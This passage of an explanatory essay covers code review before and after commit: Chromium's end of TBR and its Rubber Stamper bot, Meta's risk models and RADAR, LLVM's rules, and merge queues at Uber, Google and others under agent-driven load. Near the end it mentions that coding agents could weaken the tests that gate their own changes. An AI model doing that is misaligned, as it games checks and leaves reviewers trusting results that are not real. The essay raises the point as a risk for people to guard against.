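| Clean revert of a recent commit | Commit first, review later | A bot can replace the reviewer, but not the owner |
| Other urgent repair to a broken build | Commit first, review later | Another committer must approve it first |
| Mechanical change across many directories | One review first, with TBR for the remaining owners | One review first, and an authorised person can waive the remaining owners' approvals |
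| Documentation | Commit first, review later | Review first |
| Exact copy of a reviewed change to another branch | Commit first, review later | A bot can replace the reviewer for 14 days |

An author adds the bot, Rubber Stamper, to a change as a reviewer, and after about a minute it either approves the change or comments to explain why it can't. According to Google's *Rubber-Stamper* (2025), the bot approves a revert only if Gerrit recognises it as a pure revert, the original commit is recent enough, and the revert doesn't touch any file that the project has reserved for human review. The bot also approves changes to some harmless files, such as translations.

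Rubber Stamper can also approve a cherry-pick, which copies a commit to another branch, as Apache's backports do. It normally checks that the author hasn't altered the copied files and that the original commit is already in trunk. Chromium allows these approvals for 14 days after the original change, up from seven in an earlier version of its notice. After that, a person has to review the copy, even if it matches code that someone has already approved.

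An exact revert of a security fix reopens the hole, and a bot that compares text won't detect the problem. Chromium therefore doesn't let Rubber Stamper approve changes on an owner's behalf. If it did, anyone able to create a revert could quietly remove a security patch. The developers seem to have decided this late. On 1 December 2020, Yang (2020), in *[rubber-stamper] Add Bot-Commit, Owners-Override label*, gave the bot the power to waive owners' approvals. Two weeks later, Yang (2020), in *[rubber-stamper] Remove Owners-Override label due to security hole*, removed that power. A directory's owner can still revert a recent security patch there with only the bot's approval, unless the patch touched a reserved file.

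For mechanical changes, Chromium created the Owners-Override label, which waives the owners' approvals. Owners of the base library and a few other widely used parts can use it for edits that follow from changes to their own code. Developers planning dozens of related changes can apply for approval under a separate process. In either case, a second person still has to review each change. The label removes the need for fake TBRs and resembles the separate marker for large-scale changes that Pranke had asked for in 2018.

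A few people can still push code directly to the repository in an emergency.

### Reverts and automated updates now

A sheriff, whom Chromium now calls a gardener, can still revert a bad commit alone. The 2025 edition of Chromium's *Code Reviews* explains that the gardener applies Owners-Override to the revert and adds Rubber Stamper as the reviewer. To disable a failing test instead, the gardener needs another committer's approval, because that is a new edit and not a clean revert.

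Findit, one of Chromium's automated services, creates reverts itself. Three weeks after the new rules took effect, Nguyen (2021), in *[Findit] Add Bot-Commit +1 to Findit's revert CL*, made the service attach the label that lets an automated change be committed without human review. Nguyen had found no way to test this and suspected it could be tested only in production.

Automated updates changed in a similar way. In March 2020 a bot committed a new ChromeOS version number (Chromium, *Automated Commit*, 2020). The bot named a team's shared address as the TBR reviewer and approved the change itself, so no individual was responsible for checking the result. Later updates appear to use the bot label instead. Skia, another Google project, published a configuration file for a program that regularly updates one of Chromium's dependencies, and the file selects a setting called "CHROMIUM_BOT_COMMIT".

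These commits still enter trunk without prior human review. Under TBR, the author at least had to name someone to look at the change afterwards. For commits with the bot label, Chromium relies on automatic checks and limits on what each bot may change.

### The reasons Chromium gave

According to Chromium's notice, the project introduced the two requirements together because both affected "the integrity of Chrome source code and artifacts" (artifacts are the programs built from the code) and because developers had used TBR to bypass the owners. A single announcement was also simpler for contributors. The notice doesn't explain what prompted the project to abolish TBR, and it mentions no defect or attack that came in through TBR. It refers Google's employees to an internal page for more information.

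Only the documentation rule comes with a fuller explanation. After much discussion, a majority of senior leaders concluded that review improved documentation enough to justify the lost productivity. They promised to revisit the decision, but documentation still needed review in 2025.

### Code that changes after approval

Even without TBR, unreviewed code could get in if an author got approval and then uploaded a different version. In the 2013 discussion, Randy Smith argued that requiring a fresh review after every adjustment would make long-running changes much harder to finish. Abd-El-Malek answered that he wasn't asking for that, but that people sometimes committed "something quite different" from the reviewed code.

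In January 2022, Clinton announced in *PSA* (2022) that Gerrit would cancel existing approvals whenever an author added or removed a file. The rule followed reports of "problematic changes landing without review". Clinton withdrew it four days later because it slowed people down too much, then brought it back in August with clearer messages.

Avi Drissman, who did about 2,000 reviews a year, found that the rule roughly doubled his queue. Half the time he had already approved the change, and he approved it again unless the author pointed out something new. Peter Kasting had started to avoid adding tests late in a review, because adding a new file meant losing every approval he had. Matthew Menke doubted that the rule would stop a malicious author, who could still rewrite any file already in the change.

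Julie Parent replied for the team that October that they had made the changes "to comply with Google policy". She was explaining the 2022 rule, so her answer doesn't show why Chromium had dropped TBR in 2021.

The project has since tried to reduce reviews that add little. In *PSA*, Grieve (2024) proposed dropping the owners' approval that developers needed when one part of the browser began to use code from another, because this approval was usually "just a rubber stamp review". Chromium has also asked reviewers to respond faster. In 2019 it asked for some kind of answer within 24 hours. By 2025 it asked for useful feedback three times per working day and told change authors to add another reviewer after two working days without a response.

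## Review before and after commit at large companies

Microsoft, AMD and Meta have normally reviewed code before commit, so Google was following common company practice when it ended Chromium's "to be reviewed" changes. But some company engineers can commit first, and Meta now uses a risk model to help decide which changes can go in before review.

### Review times at Microsoft, Google and AMD

Rigby and Bird compared three Microsoft products, two projects led by Google and one internal project at AMD, using records from 2008 to 2013. In all six, review happened before changes went into the shared code.

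| Project | Reviews studied | Median time to finish | Median comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Bing | 102,000 | 14.7 hours | 4 |
| Microsoft Office | 96,000 | 18.9 hours | 3 |
| Microsoft SQL Server | 80,000 | 19.8 hours | 3 |
| Chromium OS (Google) | 39,000 | 15.7 hours | 4 |
| Android (Google) | 16,000 | 20.8 hours | 3 |
| AMD project | 7,000 | 17.5 hours | no figure |

A typical review had two active reviewers, although authors at Microsoft usually invited three or four. The median change was 44 lines at Android and AMD and 78 in Chromium OS. Microsoft's changes were also larger than those in the open-source archives, but much smaller than those in formal inspections at the telecoms company Lucent in the 1990s, which typically covered 263 lines.

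These reviews before commit were faster than typical RTC reviews in the open-source archives and took about as long as the slower CTR reviews there. Where paid colleagues respond within a working day, switching to CTR probably saves less time than it saved Apache's volunteers.

At Microsoft, review before commit depended on habit and team rules. The review tool was not connected to version control, so the tool could not stop an engineer from committing a change before a reviewer approved it.

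Developers also learned about code they hadn't written by reviewing it. The median Chromium OS developer had changed 24 files, but had changed or reviewed 43. Reviews after commit could spread knowledge in the same way if people did them.

Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) collected more recent guidance from companies in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* Google expected reviewers to give feedback within 24 working hours. It told engineers that 100 lines was usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 usually too large. Meta's rule in 2022 was that "every diff [proposed change] must be reviewed, without exception".

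### What developers think of committing first

In autumn 2022 Kudrjavets and Rastogi also surveyed 75 developers, 39 from industry and 36 from open source, and asked what review after commit could improve. Speed was the most common answer, chosen by 64% of the industry group and 48% of the open-source group. The groups differed more on job satisfaction, chosen by 46% of the industry developers and 24% of the open-source developers.

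Few respondents wanted to abolish review, and more than nine in ten in each group thought it valuable. But 56% of the industry group and 41% of the open-source group would let engineers commit without any review if the project needed it. Kudrjavets and Rastogi give the example of an engineer who has a likely fix for an application that no longer builds.

They recommend that teams made up mostly of experienced engineers let those engineers decide when to ask for a review. They warn that choosing who qualifies could divide a team, and that people who get used to committing freely might stop asking for reviews of large changes. They also describe senior developers from their own time in industry who ignore the official process or approve each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". A company's records would show these immediate approvals as RTC.

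The survey measured opinions, not the effects of either policy. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, their own contacts and several open-source projects. Of the respondents, 62% had more than ten years' experience, which gave many of them an obvious reason to favor a rule that exempts senior engineers.

### Audits in Phabricator

Meta reviews code in Phabricator, an open-source web tool that supports both policies. Teams use one part for "review", which normally blocks a change until the reviewers are satisfied, and another for "audit", which starts after the change is in the shared code and blocks nothing. An early edition of Phabricator's *Audit User Guide* described audits as a way to deploy code immediately "while still doing code review eventually".

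According to the *Audit User Guide* from Phorge, the community that continues Phabricator's development, an author can request an audit by naming someone in the commit message, and colleagues can add auditors later on the commit's web page. A team can also write rules that request audits automatically, based on details such as the author or the files changed.

In the guide's example, Alice commits some JavaScript and a rule sends a request to Bailey, the project's JavaScript lead. Bailey ignores it at first because it isn't blocking anything. At the end of the week she finds a few minor problems, comments on them and selects "Raise Concern", which returns the commit to Alice's queue. Alice commits a correction and asks Bailey to verify it. Bailey then accepts the commit, which closes the audit.

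A small team can have the tool request an audit of every commit that had no earlier review. The request goes to everyone and closes when one person approves the commit. Disqus, which makes a commenting system for websites, wanted a rule like this, according to Phabricator's *Allow Herald to trigger audits for users or projects*.

Like Tailscale's bot, such a rule keeps a list of unreviewed changes. It guarantees only that a review is requested, although Phorge's developers claim that it effectively enforces the principle that someone should look at every commit. If Bailey never opens her request, Alice's code stays in use and the request stays on the list.

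In the *User Guide*, Phorge's own developers recommend review before commit to any team that can manage it, with audits for less important changes, and admit that this advice is "super biased". They argue that authors have less reason to fix a problem promptly once their change is committed, and that a suggestion to redesign the code is less attractive by then. Carter Kozak made a similar complaint about late discussion at Log4j.

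### Meta's risk scores

An audit rule can select commits by author or file. Meta (2025) also describes a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident in a running service. The company trained a language model on past changes labelled 0 or 1 according to whether they had caused an incident. When an engineer proposes a new change, the model predicts its label, and the score comes from the probabilities it assigns to 0 and 1.

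Meta first used risk scores during code freezes, when teams stop most changes for a sensitive period such as the holiday shopping season. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier statistical model on past changes and compared it with lists of important files drawn up by Meta's experts. The experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of all changes, including 38% of those that caused outages. With the same number of changes held back, the model would have caught 60.8% of those that caused outages.

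These percentages imply that a change on the experts' lists was about 1.6 times as likely to cause an outage as any other change, while a change flagged by the model was about four times as likely to cause one as a change it passed. The model would still have passed nearly four in ten of the changes that caused outages.

Meta then used the model over a winter holiday period. It held back 16% of changes, and authors were able to commit about a third of those by giving a reason. Engineers committed 42% more changes than in the previous year's holiday period, while outages fell by 52%. Other things at Meta may have changed between the two winters, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

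According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), an author whose change was held back could also rework it to lower its score, wait for the freeze to end, or ask a manager to accept one of a set of standard reasons.

Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar model for the freezes it imposes during live events. About 5% of its commits have caused incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). On data from 2024, 92.6% of the commits the model flagged were risky, and it flagged 78.8% of all risky commits. If the test data had the usual 5% of risky commits, the model would flag about 43 of every 1,000 commits for human review and miss about 11 of the 50 that cause incidents.

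Meta also uses its score outside freezes to get extra review for the riskiest 5% of changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 such changes. In the treatment group, the review tool added a recommended reviewer and warned the change's author if they tried to commit without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

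The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. Because Meta assigned changes at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of two winters. But the first figure is based on the model's risk scores, not the number of incidents. Reviewers may have made the code safer, or authors may have revised it in ways that lowered its score without making it safer.

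### Reviews that Meta defers or waives

Meta usually required at least one reviewer to accept a change before it was committed, according to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that makes exceptions for changes it classes as low-risk. Meta introduced it because reviewers were falling behind. The number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and a shrinking share of changes were reviewed within 24 hours.

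| Source of the change | Main checks before commit | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, standard checks | Author's role, files affected, risk score, review by a language model | After commit |
| Engineer, stricter checks | The same checks, then stricter ones | None |
| AI agent following an approved set of instructions | Record of those instructions over 60 days, daily limit, risk score, review by a language model | None required, but a person can reject the change during a delay before commit |
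| Fixed script that engineers have already approved | No AI review of each change | None |

Only the first row is commit-then-review. To qualify, an engineer's change must have a risk score in the lowest 5% (the default threshold), and the language model must find nothing risky in it. The author can then commit immediately or wait for a reviewer. The delay for an AI agent's changes is closer to lazy RTC, since silence counts as approval before the commit.

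Apache relies mainly on trust in the committer, who may make any simple fix without asking. Meta trusts a wider range of people but puts more limits on which changes are eligible. Software engineers, data scientists and anyone who committed more than ten changes in the past year can qualify if they also take turns on call for running services. The system excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law and anything that needs additional reviews.

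RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and committed 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. RADAR selects changes that should be safe anyway, such as the removal of unused code, so these ratios don't show that automated review is safer than human review. A fair test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or to a person.

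The ratios may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because Adams and colleagues calculated them from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't commit. If all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it did commit, the revert rate would be about half that of other changes, and the incident rate still only about one thirty-first. Meta's experts examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of the faults, though the footnote reporting this is awkwardly worded.

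The claimed time savings are less clear. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would reduce the time to zero. They also report a 35% reduction in review time, which is possible. They mention a network analysis suggesting that the speed is currently worth the loss of shared knowledge, but present no results from it.

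Adams and colleagues do not report how many changes by engineers went in with a deferred review, or how many of those reviews later took place. The same figures are missing for Chromium's TBR changes. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's engineers usually do these reviews later or forget about them.

### LLVM's rules for review after commit

LLVM, a collection of compilers and related tools to which many companies contribute, lets authors judge whether to commit a patch before it is reviewed. The project expects developers to get a review before committing a significant patch. They may commit first if the patch is small or they own the component, but only if the community is likely to agree with it. If they have any doubt, they should ask for a review.

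LLVM developers can commit small, uncontroversial patches without asking anyone, but once they send a patch out for review, they must wait for explicit approval. They may not treat silence as assent or set a deadline for objections, although committers at Lucene and Solr may.

After a commit, the author must respond promptly to comments and make any changes the review requires. If the author doesn't, others may revert the patch. LLVM tells reviewers to raise anything they would have raised before the commit, however late they notice it. If a long time has passed, reviewers may do better to write a new patch themselves, since the original author may have left the project.

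It is easier to get a change removed at LLVM than at Apache, where a veto needs a technical justification. At LLVM, any community member with a concern serious enough to have needed discussion before the commit can ask for a revert, and the author must revert the change promptly. The patch then generally needs further review before it can return, and the person who objected has to take part. LLVM stresses that a revert doesn't mean the author did anything wrong and that the same patch may return almost unchanged.

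This removes the advantage that the committed dependencies had at Commons Compress. It also means that an author can temporarily lose working code from trunk because of a mistaken objection.

These rules help only if someone reads the patch. When LLVM still used Subversion, the project explained in a passage on code owners that it had to "guarantee" a later review of every patch committed without one. Under the current code-review policy, at least one technical expert should review every patch. If no other expert is reviewing a patch, the relevant maintainer must review it or help find an expert who will. But the policy describes no way to check that this happens when a developer commits before review.

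## Automated tests and merge queues as the gate before commit

Automated tests are easier to enforce than a later review, because a repository can refuse any change that hasn't passed them. These presubmit tests work with either review policy. Under RTC, they can run while the reviewer reads the change. A CTR project can run them before the commit and review the change afterwards, which is close to what Ralph Goers was willing to accept for Log4j.

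According to Micco's *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016), Google tests a change before commit to decide whether to accept it, and again afterwards to decide whether the project is ready for release. The second round is needed partly because two changes that each pass their tests can still break trunk when combined.

### How two working changes break trunk

Suppose an online shop's trunk contains a function called `add_tax`, and two developers start work from the same copy.

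```python
# shop.py in trunk
def add_tax(price):
    return price * 1.2

# Change A renames the function in shop.py
def price_with_tax(price):
    return price * 1.2

# Change B adds a new file, invoice.py
from shop import add_tax

def invoice_total(prices):
    return sum(add_tax(p) for p in prices)
```

Change A updates every use of the old name, and its tests pass. Change B's tests also pass, because they run on a copy of the code that still has `add_tax`. The changes touch different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But `invoice.py` now imports a function that no longer exists, and the program fails when it loads that file.

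Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, measured how often this happened at the ride-hailing company Uber. They looked at changes that were waiting to enter its Android and iOS code at the same time and touched the same parts of it. With two such changes, the second had a 5% chance of passing by itself but failing in combination with the first. With 16, the last had a 40% chance of failing this way. Changes between one and ten hours behind trunk had a 10 to 20% chance of breaking it.

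Changes can combine to cause problems that are harder to find than a missing function. Before Uber launched a new version of its app for riders, developers committed hundreds of changes within minutes, all of which had passed their tests individually. Together they made the app so slow that the launch was considerably delayed, and engineers spent hours working out which changes were responsible.

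### Testing the combination

The remedy is to test what trunk will contain after the commit. Graydon Hoare, who designed the programming language Rust, wrote the program bors around 2013 to do this. According to Huon (2015), it applied a rule that Hoare credited to Ben Elliston: "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". Bors' *What does homu do?* describes what had been the more common practice, in which projects merged a change first, then tested trunk and told developers to fix whatever had broken.

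A merge queue applies the rule to a line of waiting changes. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The author adds a change to the queue, usually after a reviewer has approved it.
2. The queue makes a temporary copy of the latest trunk and applies the change to it.
3. It builds the program from that copy and runs the tests.
4. If the tests pass, the copy becomes the new trunk. If they fail, trunk stays as it was and the author gets the change back.
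5. The queue repeats the process for the next change, starting from whatever trunk now contains.

If change A goes first, the queue tests change B on a trunk without `add_tax`, and B fails. B's author then has to correct the name and try again, even though B would have passed if it had gone first.

Testing changes one at a time is safe but slow. If a build and its tests take 30 minutes, the queue can process 48 changes a day. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that the last of a thousand changes submitted in a day would wait more than 20 days.

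### Batches and what happens when one fails

A queue can save time by testing several changes as a batch and committing them all if they pass, but one bad change fails the whole batch. If each of *n* changes independently breaks the build with probability *b*, the batch passes with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

Take *b* as 2%. The table assumes that after a failure the queue tests every change in the batch separately.

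| Changes in the batch | Chance that the batch passes | Average builds needed | Builds per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% | 32.8 | 0.66 |

The batch of 50 needs more than twice as many builds per change as the batch of ten, because it fails nearly two times in three. The result depends heavily on the quality of the changes. At *b* = 5%, a batch of ten passes 60% of the time and a batch of 50 passes 8% of the time.

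A queue can do better by splitting a failed batch in half. Suppose it tests changes 1 to 8 together, and the batch fails because number 6 is bad. The queue then tests 1 to 4, which pass and go into trunk. It tests 5 and 6 on top of those, which fail, and then 5 without 6, which passes. So it rejects 6 and tests 7 and 8 together. This takes five builds, compared with nine if the queue had tested every change separately after the first failure. But at 30 minutes a build, 7 and 8 have waited two and a half hours, instead of the half hour they would have waited in a batch without number 6.

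The formula is somewhat optimistic because it treats failures as independent. A larger batch also contains more pairs of changes that might conflict, as Uber's figures suggest.

Chromium's Commit Queue, as Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described it in 2019, first checked that each change compiled. Every few hours it batched the changes that compiled and tested them together for about four hours. If the batch failed, the queue rejected all of it, and the sheriffs had to work out whose change caused the failure while everyone else waited for another round. A batch can also pass with a broken change in it if a later change in the batch repairs the fault, but nobody can safely release or return to the version between the two.

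### How Uber's SubmitQueue guesses ahead

In one week before Uber introduced its own queue, SubmitQueue, the trunk of its iOS code was "green" (passing every build step and test) only 52% of the time. The company wanted the safety of a single queue without the wait, so it had SubmitQueue start testing each change before the changes ahead of it had been accepted or rejected.

Suppose three changes that might conflict are waiting in the queue. Change 2 needs a test on top of change 1 if change 1 passes, and on the existing trunk if it fails. Change 3 has four possible starting points, depending on which of the first two pass. That makes seven possible builds, or 2ⁿ − 1 for *n* changes, but the queue will use only *n* of the results. Testing every possibility for ten changes would take 1,023 builds, and 1,013 of them would go unused.

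SubmitQueue therefore estimates how likely it is to need each build. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that changes 1 and 2 pass by themselves, and *c* the chance that they conflict:

- the build of 1 and 2 together is needed with probability *p*₁
- the build of 2 alone is needed with probability 1 − *p*₁
- the build of all three is needed with probability *p*₁ × (*p*₂ − *c*)

If each change has a 95% chance of passing and the chance of a conflict is 5%, the chance of needing a build is 95% for changes 1 and 2 together, 5% for change 2 alone, and about 86% for all three. With enough machines for three builds, the queue would simultaneously build change 1 alone, changes 1 and 2 together, and all three. If change 1 fails, the queue stops the builds that include it and starts others.

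The estimates come from a statistical model that Uber trained on past changes. Signs that a change would pass included speculative builds that had already passed and successful tests before submission. The developer's name was also a strong predictor, partly because people who work on the same features tend to conflict with each other. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that the model was 97% accurate. That figure is less impressive if most changes pass anyway, since a model that always predicted success would also score well.

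SubmitQueue also looks for changes that cannot affect each other. Uber's build system divides the code into units and records the dependencies between them. If two changes affect no unit in common, the queue can usually test and commit them separately. But a change that alters the dependencies themselves requires a more careful comparison. Only 7.9% of iOS changes altered them over five months.

### Trunk health and waiting time at Uber

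To measure the value of the predictions, Uber's engineers replayed iOS changes from the first nine months of 2018 at fixed rates. They compared several methods with an imaginary queue that knew every result in advance. These are the times from submission to a decision, as multiples of that ideal, with 500 changes an hour:

| Method | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| SubmitQueue, 500 machines | 1.3 | 1.2 |
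| Assume that every change will pass, 500 machines | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Treat passing and failing as equally likely, 500 machines | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| One at a time, with unrelated changes in parallel | 80 | 129 |

The comparison with the ideal queue is better evidence than the 97%, because it shows how much time the wrong guesses added. SubmitQueue still needed a lot of hardware, and with 100 machines its median time was 2.6 times the ideal queue's.

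Uber reports that its trunks stayed green after the launch. This follows from the design, since only tested versions could become trunk. This means that developers stopped breaking each other's builds, but the engineers didn't measure whether fewer defects reached riders. Of the 40 employees who answered an internal survey, 93% thought that an always-green trunk made them more productive.

*CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses in the first version of Uber's system. It abandoned an estimated 40 to 65% of builds before they finished, and it made small changes wait behind large ones. Uber now lets a small change go first if its build gives the same result with and without the large one. In July 2024 Uber also began predicting how long builds would take and skipping those it was unlikely to need.

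In the company's Go code, the average number of builds per change fell from 3.4 to 1.9, and the 95th-percentile wait fell from 34 minutes to 19. The same wait fell from 15 minutes to 10 for iOS and from 25 to 17 for Android. These figures compare about ten weeks before the change with the weeks after it, so something else may have contributed, but waits fell in all three codebases.

Uber's queue delays a change by minutes, plus the time the tests take. In Rigby and Bird's study of Microsoft, Google and AMD, median review times ranged from 15 to 21 hours. A team that wants faster commits can therefore save much more time by shortening or deferring the review than by dropping the tests.

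Few teams can easily copy SubmitQueue, though. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) warns that a company might have to replace its whole testing infrastructure to do so, because the method depends on a sophisticated build system.

### Why Google tests some commits later

At Google, running even one full round of tests for every commit eventually took too much computing power. In 2017 its developers were committing about once a second. Memon, Gao and colleagues (2017) explain in *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* that demand grew because the numbers of commits and tests both kept increasing. Google's main testing system instead ran the outstanding tests on a snapshot of trunk, typically every 45 minutes at busy times. At one commit a second, that is about 2,700 commits between snapshots. Memon's team also saw delays of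 up to nine hours.

Although Google requires review and presubmit tests before commit, it runs other tests after commit, much as CTR leaves review until after commit. A commit that breaks one of these later tests stays in trunk until somebody sees the result and fixes it.

Google reduces testing by using recorded dependencies to run only the tests that rely on the changed files, directly or indirectly. This still selects far more tests than necessary. In a month of data from 2016, it selected about 5.56 million test targets (a target is one test or a group of them), but only about 68,000, or 1.2%, detected a genuine breakage or repair. Tests more than ten dependency steps away from the changed code hardly ever detected either.

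Memon and colleagues proposed running tests less often if they almost never fail, though any such selection risks skipping a test that would have failed. They also found that files recently edited by three or more developers broke noticeably more often than files edited by two, which could help a company decide where to test more thoroughly.

### Flaky tests

Sometimes a failure is caused by the test rather than the code change. A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code, perhaps because a server it contacts was slow to reply. In the month of Google data, about 115,000 targets both passed and failed at least once, and Memon's team classed 40% of these as flaky.

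*A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) cites two other figures from Google: 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. In a later analysis, Google found flaky runs in under 2% of its tests over one week. Larger tests were more likely to be flaky.

Even a low rate of false failures can do a lot of harm, because the batch formula applies to tests too. If a change must pass 1,000 tests and each fails falsely once in 1,000 runs, the change has only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing them all at the first attempt. A false failure can cause a merge queue to remove a sound change or to search the wrong half of a batch for a faulty one.

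Developers can have the queue rerun a failed test, but a real bug that appears only occasionally may get through on the second attempt. The race conditions in FreeBSD's WireGuard driver were bugs of this general kind. *A Qualitative Study* describes a worse outcome, in which developers lose trust in the tests, ignore the warnings and commit code with real failures.

### How queues cope with coding agents

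Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the software company HashiCorp, thinks merge queues will become "completely untenable" if agents produce ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many changes. Danjou quotes him in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait* and agrees that a queue that tests one change at a time will fail, but argues that a queue can handle the load with batches and speculative builds if the company can afford the tests. Danjou runs Mergify, which sells merge queues, and says readers should discount his view accordingly.

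*The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) reports that Mergify's own engineers went from 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026, far from a hundredfold rise. The figures come from one company's main repository and exclude pull requests from bots.

Base Power, an energy company with about 100 employees, has much heavier use and does not sell a merge queue, although its account is also a recruitment advertisement. In *Merge, Don't Queue*, Reis (2026) writes that the company's most prolific engineers submit more than 200 pull requests a week with the help of agents. One such engineer would take up more than half the capacity of a queue that tested one change every 30 minutes around the clock.

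Nobody at Base could review that many changes thoroughly. The company uses AI reviewers and now runs slow tests before the merge, where teams often run them overnight or before a release. The slow tests made queueing worse, because one change that needed a long test held up everybody behind it. Base looked at commercial merge queues, then built its own, which records the parts of the code each change affects. A change goes into trunk without another test run if it doesn't overlap with anything that has landed since its last test or anything currently being tested.

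About 40% of Base's merges now skip the second test. Reis reports that the median time to reach trunk fell roughly tenfold, while contributions more than doubled after March. He gives no figures for reverts or incidents, so the effect on safety is less well documented. The shortcut also relies on complete dependency records. If they miss a link between two changes, both changes can skip the second test and then fail together in trunk.

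Some developers queue changes on their own machine before sharing them. Smith (2026) wrote a small merge queue for a single developer with many agents working on the same code at once.

exe.dev (2026), a company with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that finding breakages after commit does not work for agents. They are "always new to a codebase", so they keep breaking parts that they weren't paying attention to. People who know the code have a better idea of what to test, and break trunk rarely enough for an automatic email to be sufficient. The company offers experience and not measurements, but if it is right, a project that lets agents commit before review has all the more reason to test their changes first.

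The merge queue can also fail. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) said it was preparing for 30 times its current scale, mainly because work by agents had accelerated since December. On 23 April, its merge queue began producing faulty commits when it combined several pull requests using one common setting. Later merges silently undid earlier ones. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. According to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the fault lasted from 16:05 to 20:43 UTC, and GitHub first notified the public at 19:50.

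The Stack (2026) quotes GitHub's explanation that this happened because new code for an unreleased feature was active when it should have been switched off. Heavy traffic was not a direct cause. The fault affected well under 0.1% of the pull requests merged that day, but a merge queue's guarantee depends on committing exactly what it tested. Rerunning the tests might not have exposed the fault, because undoing a change can also remove its tests.

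### What the tests can't judge

A good gate stops code that doesn't build, changes that clash when combined, and any behaviour that contradicts an existing test. It would catch the renamed `add_tax`. Suppose instead that change A had kept the name but made the function return only the tax. The combined program would run but undercharge every customer, and the queue would block it only if a test checked an invoice total.

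The same limit applies to security. A test would have caught Apache's path traversal flaw only if somebody had thought to send the server that kind of address. A particular header triggered PHP's backdoor, and no ordinary test would include it.

Tests also can't correct a mistaken requirement. If the shop should charge a lower tax on books and the developer doesn't know this, the code and the test will probably both use 20%. A reviewer from the accounts team might spot the error quickly.

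Poor design also gets through tests and merge queues. Danjou, who sells such a gate, concedes that ten changes by agents can pass the tests separately and together and still leave "three flavors of the same helper" in the code. A new dependency like the ones at Commons Compress can pass every test, and maintainers would reject some agent-written code that passes them all.

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. Reis acknowledges that a change could therefore weaken the tests that gate it, and Base still requires people to review changes to tests. Repository rules can force that review when an agent edits or deletes an existing test. They help less with a new test that checks too little, because someone has to read it alongside the code to see what is missing.

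## Trunk-based development and the cost of undoing a change

Some faults get past both the tests and the reviewer. The damage then depends on how many people run the faulty code and how soon somebody stops it. Supporters of CTR often argue that a bad commit is easy to undo, and in trunk it usually is. Once the code is running, undoing the change can be slow, and at Knight Capital in 2012 an attempt to do so made the losses worse.

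### Small changes, straight to trunk

In trunk-based development, developers combine their work in trunk every day or so instead of keeping it on separate branches for weeks. According to the *Five-minute overview* on the reference website Trunk-Based Development, they do this because code kept separate for long may be hard to merge, break something unexpected or duplicate a colleague's work. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), the annual report of a software delivery research programme that now belongs to Google Cloud, associates effective trunk-based development with fewer than three active branches, each merged in less than a day.

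Trunk-based development works with either review-then-commit or commit-then-review. Trunk-Based Development's *Styles and Trade-offs* describes three ways to do it. Developers can commit directly to trunk, open pull requests from very short-lived branches, or send each patch through a review tool such as Gerrit. Teams that use pull requests or a review tool normally review before commit, as Google does. Teams that commit directly can review afterwards, then correct or revert changes. Some of them write code in pairs and count that as the review, so a second person may have read the code before it was committed.

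The website suggests direct commits for up to 100 committers and review tools for up to 40,000. These are rules of thumb, and the pace of work matters more than the headcount. A broken commit is easy to identify and revert if the build takes ten seconds and someone commits every five minutes. With a five-minute build and a commit every ten seconds, about 30 more commits arrive before the first build finishes. A developer who runs several coding agents counts as several committers.

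According to Trunk-Based Development's *Committing straight to the trunk*, some teams use a script that fetches only commits that have passed the tests, so that colleagues don't download a broken commit before anyone reverts it.

Trunk-based teams are supposed to be able to release trunk at any time. But a feature that takes two weeks to write will be in trunk unfinished for most of that time, so developers need a way to release its code without running it.

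### One risky change, step by step

Suppose the online shop from the merge-queue example has to start charging a lower tax on books. A developer writes the new calculation next to the old one and lets a feature flag, a switch outside the code, choose between them:

```python
def total(basket, customer):
    if flag_is_on("book_tax", customer):
        return total_with_book_tax(basket)
    return total_with_single_tax(basket)
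```

The change then reaches customers in stages:

1. The developer commits the code with the flag off. Every customer still gets the old calculation.
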